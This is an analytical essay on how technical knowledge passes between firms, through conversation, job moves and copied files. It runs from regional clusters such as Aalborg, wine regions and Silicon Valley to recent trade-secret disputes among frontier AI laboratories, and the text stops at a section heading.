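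Embeddedness suggests that business news is not freely available to every firm in a cluster. If firms form links with the contacts of their contacts and return favours, the same groups keep talking among themselves, whatever the subject. A newcomer would have trouble getting into either the business or the technical network. Researchers who followed a Chilean wine cluster over time similarly found that returned favours, links with contacts of contacts, and differences in what the firms knew helped keep an informal hierarchy of firms stable.

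### What names add and what they leave out

With a map of contacts, a researcher can see who would be cut off if one firm closed, and whether a remark made in one winery could reach another through an intermediary. Dahl and Pedersen counted 33 engineers in Aalborg who had learned about new products, but without such a map they couldn't tell whether the engineers had 33 separate sources or shared one. A map also lets a researcher compare the two ends of a link. If an oenologist claims to have helped a neighbour who doesn't remember it, the researcher knows to treat the claim with care.

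The drawback is that respondents lose their anonymity, at least to the researcher. An oenologist who shares something the owner would rather keep secret has good reason not to name the recipient in an interview. People may also exaggerate how much they have helped others, because it makes them look knowledgeable. The first error understates the flow of advice and the second overstates it, and both probably distort the results most where advice is most sensitive.

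Giuliani's maps rely on one person to answer for each firm. This does little harm in a small winery, where one oenologist may be the only specialist. At Nokia's or Ericsson's offices in Aalborg, it would have missed nearly all the contacts, because hundreds of engineers each had their own friends and no manager knew all of those friends. The maps would also miss knowledge passed on by people outside the list. If two wineries hire the same consultant, he may bring what he learns at one to the other, even if the wineries have no link to each other.

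Conditions in the wine industry also favour sharing. Giuliani points out that an area's good reputation raises the prices its firms can charge, so a winery that helps its neighbour make better wine may benefit from it. A phone maker gets no such benefit when a rival's phone improves. Most wineries also spend little on research compared with electronics firms. If most wineries still declined to advise each other, direct rivals that have spent heavily on their methods would probably share even less, although their engineers might also have more to gain from asking.

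*What Drives Innovative Output in Emerging Clusters*, Giuliani's study of two wine clusters in Italy and Chile, found that a firm's own knowledge and its sources outside the cluster explained its innovation better than its place in the local network did. Good local connections did not make up for a lack of skilled staff.

The ratings from 1 to 3 measure how much a link contributed to the receiving firm, not what the advice was. One oenologist who tells a neighbour how to restart a stalled fermentation may be repeating a textbook, while another might describe the blend behind the employer's best wine. If both neighbours found the advice very useful, both links would get a 3.

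## Silicon Valley: talk between firms and moves between firms

The belief that engineers at rival firms talk freely comes more from Silicon Valley than from any of the places described so far. Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* draws on more than one hundred interviews to explain why the Valley's computer industry recovered from a slump in the 1980s while the industry along Route 128 did not. According to the summary in *Inside-Out* (Saxenian 1996), Silicon Valley's firms competed fiercely but learned from each other about new markets and technologies, partly through joint work and partly through conversations between their engineers. Along Route 128, large corporations made most of what they needed themselves, expected secrecy and loyalty, and kept their engineers' networks inside the firm.

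Silicon Valley and Route 128 had about the same number of technology jobs in 1975. By 1990 Silicon Valley's firms had added about 150,000, three times as many as Route 128's. Saxenian argues that costs cannot explain the gap, because land prices and wages were higher in the Valley and tax rates were similar. She argues that cuts in military spending cannot explain it either, because the Massachusetts downturn began in 1984, when the value of military contracts there was still rising.

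These figures show that one region did better, and her interviews suggest why, but there is no count of what engineers told each other. With only two regions to compare, any other difference between them could also be the cause. One of her main examples compares two makers of engineering workstations, Apollo near Boston and Sun in the Valley. Apollo was first to the market, in 1980, but it designed its own processor and used an operating system that made its machines incompatible with other makers' machines. Sun adopted the existing UNIX system and made its specifications widely available. By 1989 Sun led the industry, and Hewlett-Packard had bought Apollo, which had fallen to fourth place. But publishing specifications is a company policy, and a supplier in Texas could read them as easily as one in the Valley, so the example is weak evidence about what Sun's engineers told their friends.

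Saxenian's *Institutions and the Growth of Silicon Valley* gives more direct evidence of what was said. She quotes a semiconductor executive who often got calls from people asking whether he had ever run into a certain problem. He would reply that he had, "seven or eight years ago", and suggest a few things to try. He was giving technical help to people at other firms, possibly competitors. But the solution was years old in an industry that changed quickly, so sharing it probably did his employer little harm. His help resembles the small favours that engineers did each other in Aalborg.

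Firms in the Valley also passed on much more valuable knowledge under contract. The American military did not like to depend on one manufacturer for an important part, so it encouraged a second firm to learn to make the part. Saxenian reports that the second firm typically received the product's specifications and the prized details of the manufacturing process. When the Defense Department helped pay for a new product or process, it also required a licence that let anyone use the invention on government projects. An observer who found two neighbouring firms using the same process could easily have mistaken such a formal transfer for the result of informal talk.

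### News about firms

In *Mysteries of the Region*, Brown and Duguid distinguish knowledge held in firms from knowledge about firms, and they think the Valley has an unusual amount of the second kind. People know who is good at a particular task, who is reliable and what competitors are working on, because they shop in the same stores, send their children to the same schools and smoke outside the same buildings. Brown, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, was describing his own surroundings, and the essay gives examples but no measurements. In one example, competitors of the networking equipment maker 3Com fought over the market for connecting minicomputers, while 3Com's managers saw from their position in the Valley that personal computers would soon matter more. As in Huber's Cambridge interviews, market news could be more useful than a technical tip.

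*On the locality of virtual networks* (Maintz, 2010) describes similar uses of contacts among 25 people in the San Francisco Bay Area's computing and communications industries, interviewed in March 2006. They used contacts mainly to find jobs, clients, business partners and recruits, and maintained their networks as a safeguard against unemployment. A video engineer interested in television over the internet described asking a contact for ten minutes of his time, hoping to learn about suppliers and their products, and perhaps which supplier had won a big contract with AT&T. All 25 used LinkedIn, the business networking site, and the interviews were about how they used it, so the study probably overstates the share of contacts that concern jobs.

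### Phones and patents

*The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions* (2022) is the best quantitative test of talk in the Valley. Atkin, Chen and Popov quote the writer Tom Wolfe's description of young semiconductor engineers meeting after work at bars such as the Wagon Wheel to "gossip and brag and trade war stories". To measure the effects of such meetings, they used location records a data company collected from about 50 million American smartphones between September 2016 and November 2017.

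They listed 18,360 workplaces within 50 miles of Stanford University that belonged to firms with patents or patent applications. If a phone appeared in one of these buildings in at least 20 different hours in a month, they counted its owner as a worker there, which gave them more than 51,000 workers in the month with the most data. They then divided the region into squares about 150 metres across. Whenever workers from two buildings each spent at least ten minutes in the same square during the same half hour, they recorded a meeting. For each pair of workplaces, they calculated:

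meeting probability = recorded meetings / possible meetings

If the data for a given half hour include three phones from one firm and two from another, six meetings between the firms are possible. If one phone from each firm is in the same square and the others are elsewhere, the probability of a meeting is 1/6. Dividing by the number of possible meetings prevents a firm from appearing to meet others more often merely because its staff use more of the apps that report locations.

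A meeting here means only that two people were near each other. They may have been at opposite ends of a shopping centre, and either may have been an accountant rather than an engineer.

Atkin and colleagues compared the probabilities with the citations in 16,223 patent applications that Silicon Valley inventors filed between March 2017 and May 2018. They used applications rather than granted patents because patents often gain citations after filing. When they counted only the citations that applicants had supplied, the effect of meetings shrank by a little over 20% but remained clear. This partly answers the doubts about patent citations raised by earlier surveys of inventors, although applicants' attorneys may still have added some of these citations.

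Firms whose workers met more often did cite each other's patents more, but some of those meetings may have resulted from the citations, since an engineer who finds a useful patent may arrange to meet its inventor. To isolate chance meetings, Atkin and colleagues looked at the firms' neighbours. For Apple and Google, for example, they measured how often people who worked within a kilometre of Apple crossed paths with people who worked within a kilometre of Google, using only pairs of neighbouring firms whose industries had never cited each other's patents and did little business together. A cook at a catering company and a scientist at a maker of medical equipment have no professional reason to meet. If people like them often end up in the same places, the likely reason is the layout of roads, homes and cafés, which will also bring Apple's and Google's engineers together by accident.

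Atkin and colleagues used the neighbours' encounters to predict how often workers at each pair of firms would meet, then tested whether more predicted meetings went with more citations. They left out encounters within 5 km of either firm, because a firm might choose its site for the people its staff would meet nearby, or a café might open to serve both firms' staff. They also controlled for the distance and travel time between the firms and differences in their workers' income, education and race.

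They estimate that removing a quarter of the meetings in Silicon Valley would reduce citations between its firms by about 8%. This is close to the 3 to 8% effect of being in a different city that they derive from a 1993 study by Jaffe and his colleagues. They also calculate that if a quarter of the Valley's office workers worked from home, meetings would fall by about 17% and citations by about 5%.

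The favourable layout could also have made it easier to arrange meetings, so Atkin and colleagues repeated the calculation twice, once using the neighbours' encounters in office hours and once using those at night and at weekends. A café that is convenient at lunchtime should help people arrange a business meeting more than a playground they visit on Sunday. The difference between the two estimates was small enough to be random, and Atkin and colleagues conclude that they measured the effect of chance meetings. Their conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because noisy data can hide a real difference.

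The data are noisy. The typical workplace had fewer than one phone in the records per month, and 64% of workplace pairs had no recorded meeting. Atkin and colleagues added a small number to every count to take logarithms, and their results held up under several other ways of handling the zeros. Fewer than one pair in 500 had any citations. Most of the effect was on whether one firm cited another at all, and the estimate for how often it did so was too imprecise to be useful.

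Atkin and colleagues' study has circulated as a working paper since June 2022, and RePEc, an index of economics research, lists no version from after that year.

### A citation is not a leak

Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that any firm lost a secret. A patent's owner publishes the invention in return for the exclusive right to it for a limited time. An engineer who hears about a competitor's patent at lunch and later cites it has learned something anyone could have looked up. The competitor still owns the invention and may gain a licensee.

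The citation does show that the knowledge was of some use. Applicants for US patents must disclose any relevant public information they know of, so a citation they supply usually means that someone working on the application knew of the earlier invention and thought it relevant to the new one. A chance meeting may have saved that person a search, much as Huber's interviewees in Cambridge said their contacts did.

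A leaked secret would probably leave no patent citation, because a firm does not patent a method it wants to keep secret, and a competitor that learns the method has good reason not to mention it. Suppose an engineer in a café tells a competitor's engineer about a coating process that her firm has patented, and adds that it works much better if the part cools slowly, which her firm has kept secret. The competitor's next application might cite the patent but would not record the advice about cooling. Atkin and colleagues' figures therefore neither count leaked secrets nor rule them out.

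They also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the recipient paid for the knowledge, although they know of no sign that such payments are common. They cannot tell whether meetings lead firms to use more outside knowledge overall or only to cite the people they meet instead of others.

### What a new colleague brings

Atkin and colleagues also counted workers who changed jobs from one building to another, and found that 1% fewer meetings meant 1.15% fewer moves, compared with 0.27% fewer citations. They regard the estimate for moves as less reliable, because people may choose jobs near places they already visit. But it fits the comment Huber heard most often in Cambridge, that contacts help people get a job more than they help them do it. The job moves do not explain the effect of meetings on citations, which stayed the same after allowing for them.

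An engineer who changes jobs can bring knowledge that she could not have passed on in a conversation. Brown and Duguid explain this with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do it. They argue that know-how, which is largely tacit, spreads only among people who share the work. They cite the head of Chaparral Steel, who was happy to show visitors round his plant because "they can't take it home with them".

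He was probably right about most visitors, but the competitor that learned the rolling technique from von Hippel's minimill already knew how to roll steel and lacked only one method that somebody could explain. Talk can therefore give away a valuable technique if the listener already has the related skills and the technique is easy to describe.

When a technique is hard to describe, engineers can learn much more from a new colleague than from a friend in a bar. The friend can pass on only what she can put into words and thinks to mention. If someone who had built a working laser had joined one of the laboratories that were failing to build one from articles, she would have mounted the capacitor correctly out of habit, even if she did not know why it mattered. She would also have been there to help with later problems.

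A new hire can also keep her employer from repeating her former team's failures. That team may have spent a year on an approach that did not work, and firms have little reason to publish such results. A friend at her old firm might mention the failure if asked, but an engineer would have to know to ask.

Moving also changes an engineer's interests. When she talks to a competitor, she still depends on her own firm, and loyalty or fear may keep her quiet. Once she has moved, the competitor pays her salary and her success depends on its products. But a move is much easier to detect than a remark in a bar, which leaves no record. Her old employer knows that she has left, usually learns where she went, and can remind her in writing of what she agreed to keep confidential. As Breschi and Lissoni point out, she also arrives without the colleagues and routines that made some of her knowledge useful.

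### Job-hopping in the Valley

Moves between firms were very common in Silicon Valley. According to Saxenian, annual staff turnover at the region's small technology firms was close to 60% in the 1970s. A recruiter told her that two or three years was about the maximum in one job. Many engineers also left to start firms. Close to 40 semiconductor ventures of the 1960s had their origins in Fairchild Semiconductor. At an industry conference in 1969, fewer than two dozen of the 400 people present had never worked there.

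Talk between firms and moves between firms are hard to separate in this history because the moves created the contacts. Engineers who had worked together at Fairchild still trusted each other after becoming competitors, and phoned each other with problems. Saxenian notes that departing engineers took with them skills, know-how and an expanding circle of acquaintances. Her interviewees may have been right that knowledge spread quickly between firms but given conversation too much credit for it.

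Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, found that inventors in some regions, particularly Silicon Valley, were especially likely to cite important semiconductor patents from their own region, while inventors in other regions were not. If proximity were enough to spread knowledge, as Marshall thought, inventors should have favoured local patents in every region with a semiconductor industry. The study also followed holders of major patents as they moved between firms, and found that these moves influenced how knowledge spread locally.

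Almeida and Kogut also relied on patent citations, so their results concern published inventions and cannot show whether an engineer took unpublished methods to a new employer. The results may also leave out many people who matter, such as a technician who can keep a production line running but has never held a patent. Losing that technician might hurt a firm more than losing an inventor.

### Keeping knowledge when people can leave

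MIT Sloan Management Review's *What to Know About Locating in a Cluster* reports on a study that used LinkedIn profiles to trace careers in two Danish clusters, life sciences around Copenhagen and the wireless industry near Aalborg, which had faded by then. It argues that the features that attract firms to clusters also make it harder for each firm to keep proprietary knowledge. People change jobs more easily within a region than over long distances, and firms recruit from particular competitors because of what those competitors' staff know. A firm that moves to a cluster to hire experienced people therefore also makes it easier for its neighbours to hire its staff.

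The argument is plausible, but career profiles are better evidence that people moved than that their old employers lost anything. The profiles list employers, education, job functions and self-reported skills, but not which methods people took with them. A move may also do the old employer little harm. When a wireless firm closes its local office, its engineers take their knowledge to whoever hires them, but the firm may no longer have any use for it.

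The article calls the know-how that an employer cannot stop a person from taking "residual knowledge", and says that firms which use competition clauses recognise the problem. A confidentiality agreement can forbid an engineer to hand over a recipe, but it does little about residual knowledge, because she cannot unlearn how to mount a capacitor and her former employer would struggle to prove that she had used anything it owned. A competition clause keeps her away from competitors until her knowledge is out of date. Its effect on conversation is much less clear, since the Aalborg engineers with a clause had fewer outside contacts, but perhaps for other reasons.

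California law voids most contracts that bar people from a lawful trade or profession, so courts refuse to enforce most noncompete clauses, including any that would restrict moves between the AI companies around San Francisco. Atkin and colleagues note that firms there can use confidentiality agreements to limit what employees disclose, but cannot legally stop them from moving to another firm.

California's rule against non-compete clauses dates from the nineteenth century, so the Valley's job-hopping did not cause it. Courts in Massachusetts enforced reasonable clauses in the period that Saxenian studied. Legal scholars have therefore suggested that the law, more than local culture, explains why engineers moved freely between firms in the Valley but not in Massachusetts. But the same law applies in Los Angeles, which Saxenian describes as heavily dependent on defence work and without the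 Valley's innovative commercial firms. Engineers who are free to leave also need somewhere to go, and in the Valley there was usually another small firm nearby that made something similar and was hiring.

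## Frontier AI laboratories: what is known to have passed between them

Frontier AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have much in common with the firms Saxenian described. OpenAI has its offices in San Francisco, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, listed Palo Alto as its main place of business in a 2025 court filing. California law leaves their engineers free to move between the two.

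The Aalborg researchers promised several hundred engineers anonymity and asked what they had learned from friends, but what outsiders know about the AI laboratories comes mostly from lawsuits, a criminal trial and press reports about people who changed employers. Companies sue over what they think they can prove, and copying a file to a private account leaves a log that a remark over dinner does not. Court records will therefore contain plenty of copying and hardly any talk, whichever is more common.

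Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that secrets circulate socially in San Francisco. He could well have heard such conversations himself, but he was arguing for much tighter security at the time, and the claim is now more than two years old. It is also vague in the same way as the Aalborg answer "technical knowledge on new products", because a secret that goes round at parties could be a training method that no rival has, or the news that a competitor's next model is late.

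### Copied files

Linwei Ding's case has gone furthest in court. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019, and he had access to confidential information about the data centres where the company trains AI models. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account, and in December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving, he downloaded them to his own computer. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors cited more than 500 files at the trial, although their 2025 indictment had cited more than 1,000.

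Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* suggests that he wanted the files for start-up work in China. Several months after the uploads began, a young Chinese company offered to make him its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. In a document he circulated that November, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

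In January 2026 a jury found the former Google engineer Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He held that the evidence did not prove that Ding, when he did the copying, knew or intended that it would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States also imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, according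 to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

The verdict establishes that valuable knowledge left a frontier laboratory, but it went to a start-up run by the man who took it, not to another frontier laboratory. Prosecutors argued that the files could have given Ding and his companies an unfair advantage. His lawyers told the court that Zhisuan is defunct. The files covered the infrastructure for training models rather than the training methods, and using them would have required thousands of chips.

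The other case of copying is much less settled. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, who had worked on training its chatbot, Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on 25 July he renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from his company laptop to his own storage, and deleted his browser history and system logs to hide it. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI, and he resigned from xAI on 28 July. xAI states that he admitted the copying in a handwritten document and again in meetings, with his lawyer present each time.

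At a hearing in September 2025, Li's lawyer raised the right against self-incrimination because a criminal investigation was also under way. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) says Li was accused of stealing the "entire code base". xAI publicly described the material more vaguely, as cutting-edge technology with features better than ChatGPT's, and said it could save a competitor "billions in R&D dollars and years of engineering effort".

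That estimate deserves some scepticism. A company's code base includes much that any competitor must already have written for itself, such as programs that load data and restart failed jobs. xAI also compared its files with a rival's total research spending, though OpenAI had already done much of that research. A better estimate would count only what OpenAI lacked and could have used before xAI's code went out of date.

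The files in both cases were far too long to recite. Prosecutors showed the jury evidence about more than 2,000 pages that Ding had taken, and a conversation in a bar could have conveyed only a few sentences of them. Copying and talking therefore probably transmit different things, and court records of stolen files are a poor guide to how much a laboratory loses through conversation. That loss depends partly on how easily AI techniques can be put into words.

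### What a job applicant may say

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that eight employees had left for OpenAI in quick succession as part of a scheme to obtain xAI's secrets. According to *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules* (Belanger, 2026), the secrets at issue concerned xAI's data centres and Grok. Besides Li, xAI accused another engineer of moving source code to a personal laptop, but by the company's own account he deleted it while he still worked there.

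Much of the dispute concerned ordinary recruitment. The day before the alleged copying, an OpenAI recruiter had sent Li a link over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and xAI suspected that it led to cloud storage where he could upload files. OpenAI (2025) replied that the link opened a recruiting portal where Li could read documents about pay and benefits but could not upload anything. It denied asking him for code, receiving any, or knowing that he had copied any. Li never started work at OpenAI.

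Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend its complaint, according to the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). She held that xAI had described what its employees did before they left, but nothing that OpenAI itself had done. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains why xAI had to show that OpenAI had acquired, disclosed or used a secret. Courts in many places may act solely on the assumption that someone who takes a very similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. California's courts reject this reasoning because it would turn every confidentiality agreement into a non-compete clause.

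xAI had made this harder for itself. In the case against Li it had won a temporary order that kept him out of any generative AI role at OpenAI, after which OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Since he never worked there, xAI could hardly argue that OpenAI had used what he took.

xAI filed a new version in March, and Lin dismissed it on 15 June, this time without permission to amend. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that one issue was xAI's allegation that Li had disclosed its secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin found that xAI had not shown this. She treated questions about past projects as a routine part of hiring, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes her concern that employers might otherwise face liability "any time they inquire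 about a candidate's past work". The ruling ended the case against OpenAI but did not decide the separate suit against Li, or whether he had taken anything.

The presentation a candidate gives at a job interview is probably a better occasion for passing on technical knowledge than most lunches, but surveys of informal contacts leave interviews out because they are official meetings. The candidate wants to impress, and the listeners work on the same problems, so they can understand nearly everything. They hear the talk even if the candidate never joins the company, and they may interview several people from the same competitor within a few months.

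How much candidates reveal in such talks is unknown. They have reason to be careful, because a future employer may well distrust someone who gives away a previous employer's secrets. But they have to decide on the spot which parts of several years' work are confidential, and an eager candidate could easily misjudge this.

A judge has taken one such complaint more seriously. Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026) describes a dispute between two companies that label data for AI developers. In April 2026 a federal court in California ordered one of them not to use, disclose or destroy information that it had allegedly obtained by interviewing and then hiring an employee of the other. A preliminary injunction comes before any trial, so it does not settle what happened, and the companies were suppliers, not laboratories. But the order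 suggests that California's friendliness to people who change jobs has limits once a plaintiff can connect particular information with the new employer.

Hiring has also worked in xAI's favour. OpenAI pointed out in its defence that xAI's founders had come from OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. xAI told the court that OpenAI had needed seven years to release its first chatbot, while xAI had produced arguably the world's most advanced model in two. Both companies were trying to win a lawsuit, but their statements fit together. A newcomer staffed from the established laboratories should reach their level faster than they did, because its people already know which approaches work. xAI could also read published papers and spend billions on chips, so nobody can say how much of the time saved came from its recruits' experience.

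Breschi and Lissoni would not call any of this a leak, because xAI paid for the experience it hired. It later paid Li well too, arranging for him to sell about $7 million of his shares in the summer he left.

### Thinking Machines Lab and the press

In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left Thinking Machines Lab for OpenAI. Mira Murati, who leads Thinking Machines Lab, had previously worked at OpenAI. Zoph and Metz were co-founders of her company, and Schoenholz was on the founding team. Fortune (2026) relays a report by Core Memory that Murati told staff she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". The accusation also included sharing confidential information with competitors. Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive to whom Zoph would report, told her staff that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving and that Murati had fired him on the Wednesday.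 Simo added that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns.

Nobody involved has said publicly what the information was. The commentator M.G. Siegler suggested that it might have been no more than Zoph's willingness to leave, a guess that fits Simo's statement that the hiring had been in the works for several weeks. Over weeks of even friendly negotiations, a competitor learns something about how a young company is doing, whether or not anyone mentions a model. The accusation became public through a report of what Murati had told her staff, and no judge had weighed it. The evidence is too thin to count this as a case of technical leakage.

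Zoph's career also shows how one person can carry knowledge between companies. He went from OpenAI to Thinking Machines Lab and back, then left OpenAI again five months after returning (Field 2026, *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*). By then he was running OpenAI's sales of AI to businesses. Someone in that job learns which customers are buying and what they complain about, and a competitor may find that as useful as a training method.

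The affair is better evidence of leaks to the press. Murati's words to her staff appeared in Core Memory and Simo's memo appeared at Bloomberg News, and Fortune drew on both within two days. Unlike a conversation between friends, a press leak reaches every competitor at once, including those in Beijing and Paris. The leaks revealed who was leaving, who was hiring and who had fallen out with whom, which is the sort of news about firms that Brown and Duguid thought unusually plentiful in Silicon Valley.

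### Precautions

xAI described its precautions at length in the complaint against Li. It had a legal reason to do so, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. The company checks the backgrounds of people who may see its data, encrypts their devices, and trains staff who handle sensitive material and then tests them on it. Every employee signs an agreement not to disclose, use or publish confidential information, either during the job or afterwards, unless the work requires it or an officer of the company allows it. On leaving, employees must return all such material, delete their own copies and let xAI check their devices. By xAI's account, Li signed a certificate to this effect a week after copying the files.

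These measures did not prevent the alleged copying, but xAI must have suspected it quickly, since it sued less than five weeks later. Ding's uploads went on for almost a year.

The contract's definition of confidential information includes anything not public that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. An engineer who tells a friend at OpenAI that a certain supplier delivers late has arguably broken the contract, and so has one who hands over the training code. Staff who took the wording literally could hardly discuss work with anyone outside the company. Those who don't must judge for themselves what is harmless, with little help from the contract. Breschi and Lissoni thought that former colleagues judge this well.

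Another precaution is to divide secrets among staff so that each person knows little. xAI said that it restricted and controlled Li's access, but also that he had access to and responsibility for components across its entire technology. A company with 20 engineers can hardly avoid this. Google was much larger, yet the files Ding took ranged from chip designs to the software that runs a whole supercomputer.

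xAI claims trade secret protection for nearly everything it develops, from training data to tuning methods, and its staff need an officer's permission to publish confidential work. Rivals can no longer learn such things from a paper, so they have more to gain from a well-informed friend or a recruit. Huber found this on a small scale in Cambridge, where a few engineers at advanced companies valued contacts because those contacts had not yet published what they knew. Secrecy may therefore reduce the total flow of knowledge while increasing the share that passes through private conversation.

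Laboratories also try to avoid receiving secrets. OpenAI requires new employees to agree that they will not bring confidential information from a previous employer or use it in their work. The agreement protects OpenAI in court and may discourage recruits from disclosing a former employer's methods in meetings, but they will still remember which experiments failed there.

OpenAI, xAI's opponent in a lawsuit, accused xAI of being careless itself. It alleged that xAI's employees use personal messaging apps on their own devices for work, and that some kept receiving company information after they had left xAI and tried to quit the group chats. If this is true, xAI was sending information to people who had joined its competitors, without their having to ask a friend for it.

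Only one precaution in these cases was aimed directly at conversation, and a judge imposed it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which Lin signed that September, barred Li from communicating about generative AI with any employee, supplier, consultant or customer of OpenAI or another competitor until xAI had confirmed that he no longer had any of its material. Because OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, the order, read literally, would have stopped him from discussing his field with most people he was likely to meet. It was due to lapse after five weeks unless the court or the parties extended it. Its breadth suggests that it is difficult to stop someone from talking about a subject without cutting him off from his profession.

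### Why a leak is hard to see from outside

The minimill in von Hippel's account could see that a competitor had begun rolling the same shape, but AI companies seldom get such a clear sign. The lawyer writing in Mondaq notes that companies keep the details of a model's training internal, and that tracing an ability to a particular stolen file may be nearly impossible. He suggests that plaintiffs look for sudden jumps in capability, suspiciously similar features, or patent applications that could only reflect the plaintiffs' work.

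Each of these signs is unreliable between frontier laboratories. The laboratories all release better models every few months, so a jump in capability is normal. They also openly copy each other's visible features, and a company that had learned a secret method would be foolish to patent it. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* draws on older disputes for guidance, including one in which former executives of WeRide, a self-driving car company, allegedly copied its source code and founded a competitor. Such cases are easier for a court because a new company that suddenly has a working product must have got it from somewhere, whereas an established laboratory can always plausibly claim to have developed its methods independently.

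The public record contains no proven case of one frontier laboratory using another's secret. That is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because the record would look much the same whether or not laboratories had learned important techniques from each other's staff.

Some people try to infer leaks from how well models perform. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Such a short gap doesn't show that the closed laboratories' secrets are getting out, because leaks are only one of several ways to close it.

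Developers of open models read the papers that laboratories publish, and they have capable researchers who can find the same methods independently, especially once a released model has shown that something is possible. They can also copy a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it a large number of questions and training their own model on the answers, without help from any of the laboratory's employees. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions that the White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale. It isn't clear that the law would treat distillation as theft, because, as Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* points out, the secrecy of a model's parameters is much easier to defend than that of the answers it gives to the public.

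The gap depends mainly on the fastest of these routes. This table gives invented figures for how many months open developers would need to match a new closed model by each route in three scenarios.

| Route | No leaks | Slow leaks | Fast leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| copying the model's answers | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| independent discovery | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| published papers | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| leaks from staff | never | 5 | 4 |
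| gap that an observer would measure | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The observer measures four months in all three worlds, although leaks determine the pace in the third and make no difference in the other two. In practice the routes also combine, since a researcher may learn from a friend's hint which of ten published ideas to try.

The figure also depends on factors other than knowledge. If a laboratory holds back a finished model for months, its real lead is longer than the release dates suggest. An open developer may know exactly how a model was made and still trail because it has fewer chips. The estimate also compares open models with closed ones, whereas xAI, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab were arguing about what had passed between close competitors. Two closed laboratories could share all their secrets without changing the gap between their models and the open ones, provided that neither improved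 as a result.

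## Would AI staff leak peripheral or decisive techniques?

Lawsuits and model rankings don't show what laboratory staff tell each other at dinner. An indirect approach is to ask whether the reasons valuable knowledge mostly stayed inside firms in other industries also apply to AI. The cluster studies suggest four reasons: engineers are loyal, what they know is too specific to use elsewhere, outsiders cannot absorb it, and people have better sources than a friend at another firm.

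Whether AI staff would leak a technique may depend on whether it is peripheral or decisive. A technique is peripheral if its owner would lose little competitive advantage if it leaked. It is decisive if rivals lack it and learning it would by itself noticeably narrow their gap to its owner.

### Loyalty

In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Buck writes that he talks to staff at frontier laboratories all the time. Those he knows through safety research usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but other researchers occasionally volunteer things that look to him like leaks of important proprietary information. This is one well-connected person's impression, and he can't always know what a company regards as secret. His account resembles the Aalborg survey, in which most contacts passed on nothing usable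 and a minority passed on news of products.

Telling Buck something is less disloyal than telling a competitor, since he doesn't build frontier models. But he often hears gossip about one AI company from friends at another, and he thinks some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors. Some information therefore travels between laboratories through personal contacts.

Self-interest should make staff especially careful with training methods. Dahl and Pedersen summarise Schrader as arguing that a firm loses little by sharing information if the receiver is not a competitor, if the receiver could soon get the information elsewhere, or if the information concerns something on which the two firms don't compete. Usually none of these conditions holds when a researcher at one frontier laboratory describes an unpublished training method to a researcher at another. Staff who own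 shares in their employer also stand to lose money if a rival catches up.

In Brescia, though, loyalty rested on years of work with the same partners. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes people moving constantly between AI companies, which may pay repeatedly to recruit or retain the same small group. Someone who has worked at three of these companies has friends at each. Dahl and Pedersen expected contacts to trade low-value knowledge at first and more valuable knowledge once they trusted each other. If that is right, old colleagues who have swapped harmless tips for years are more likely than strangers to share a serious secret.

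### Similar systems and capable listeners

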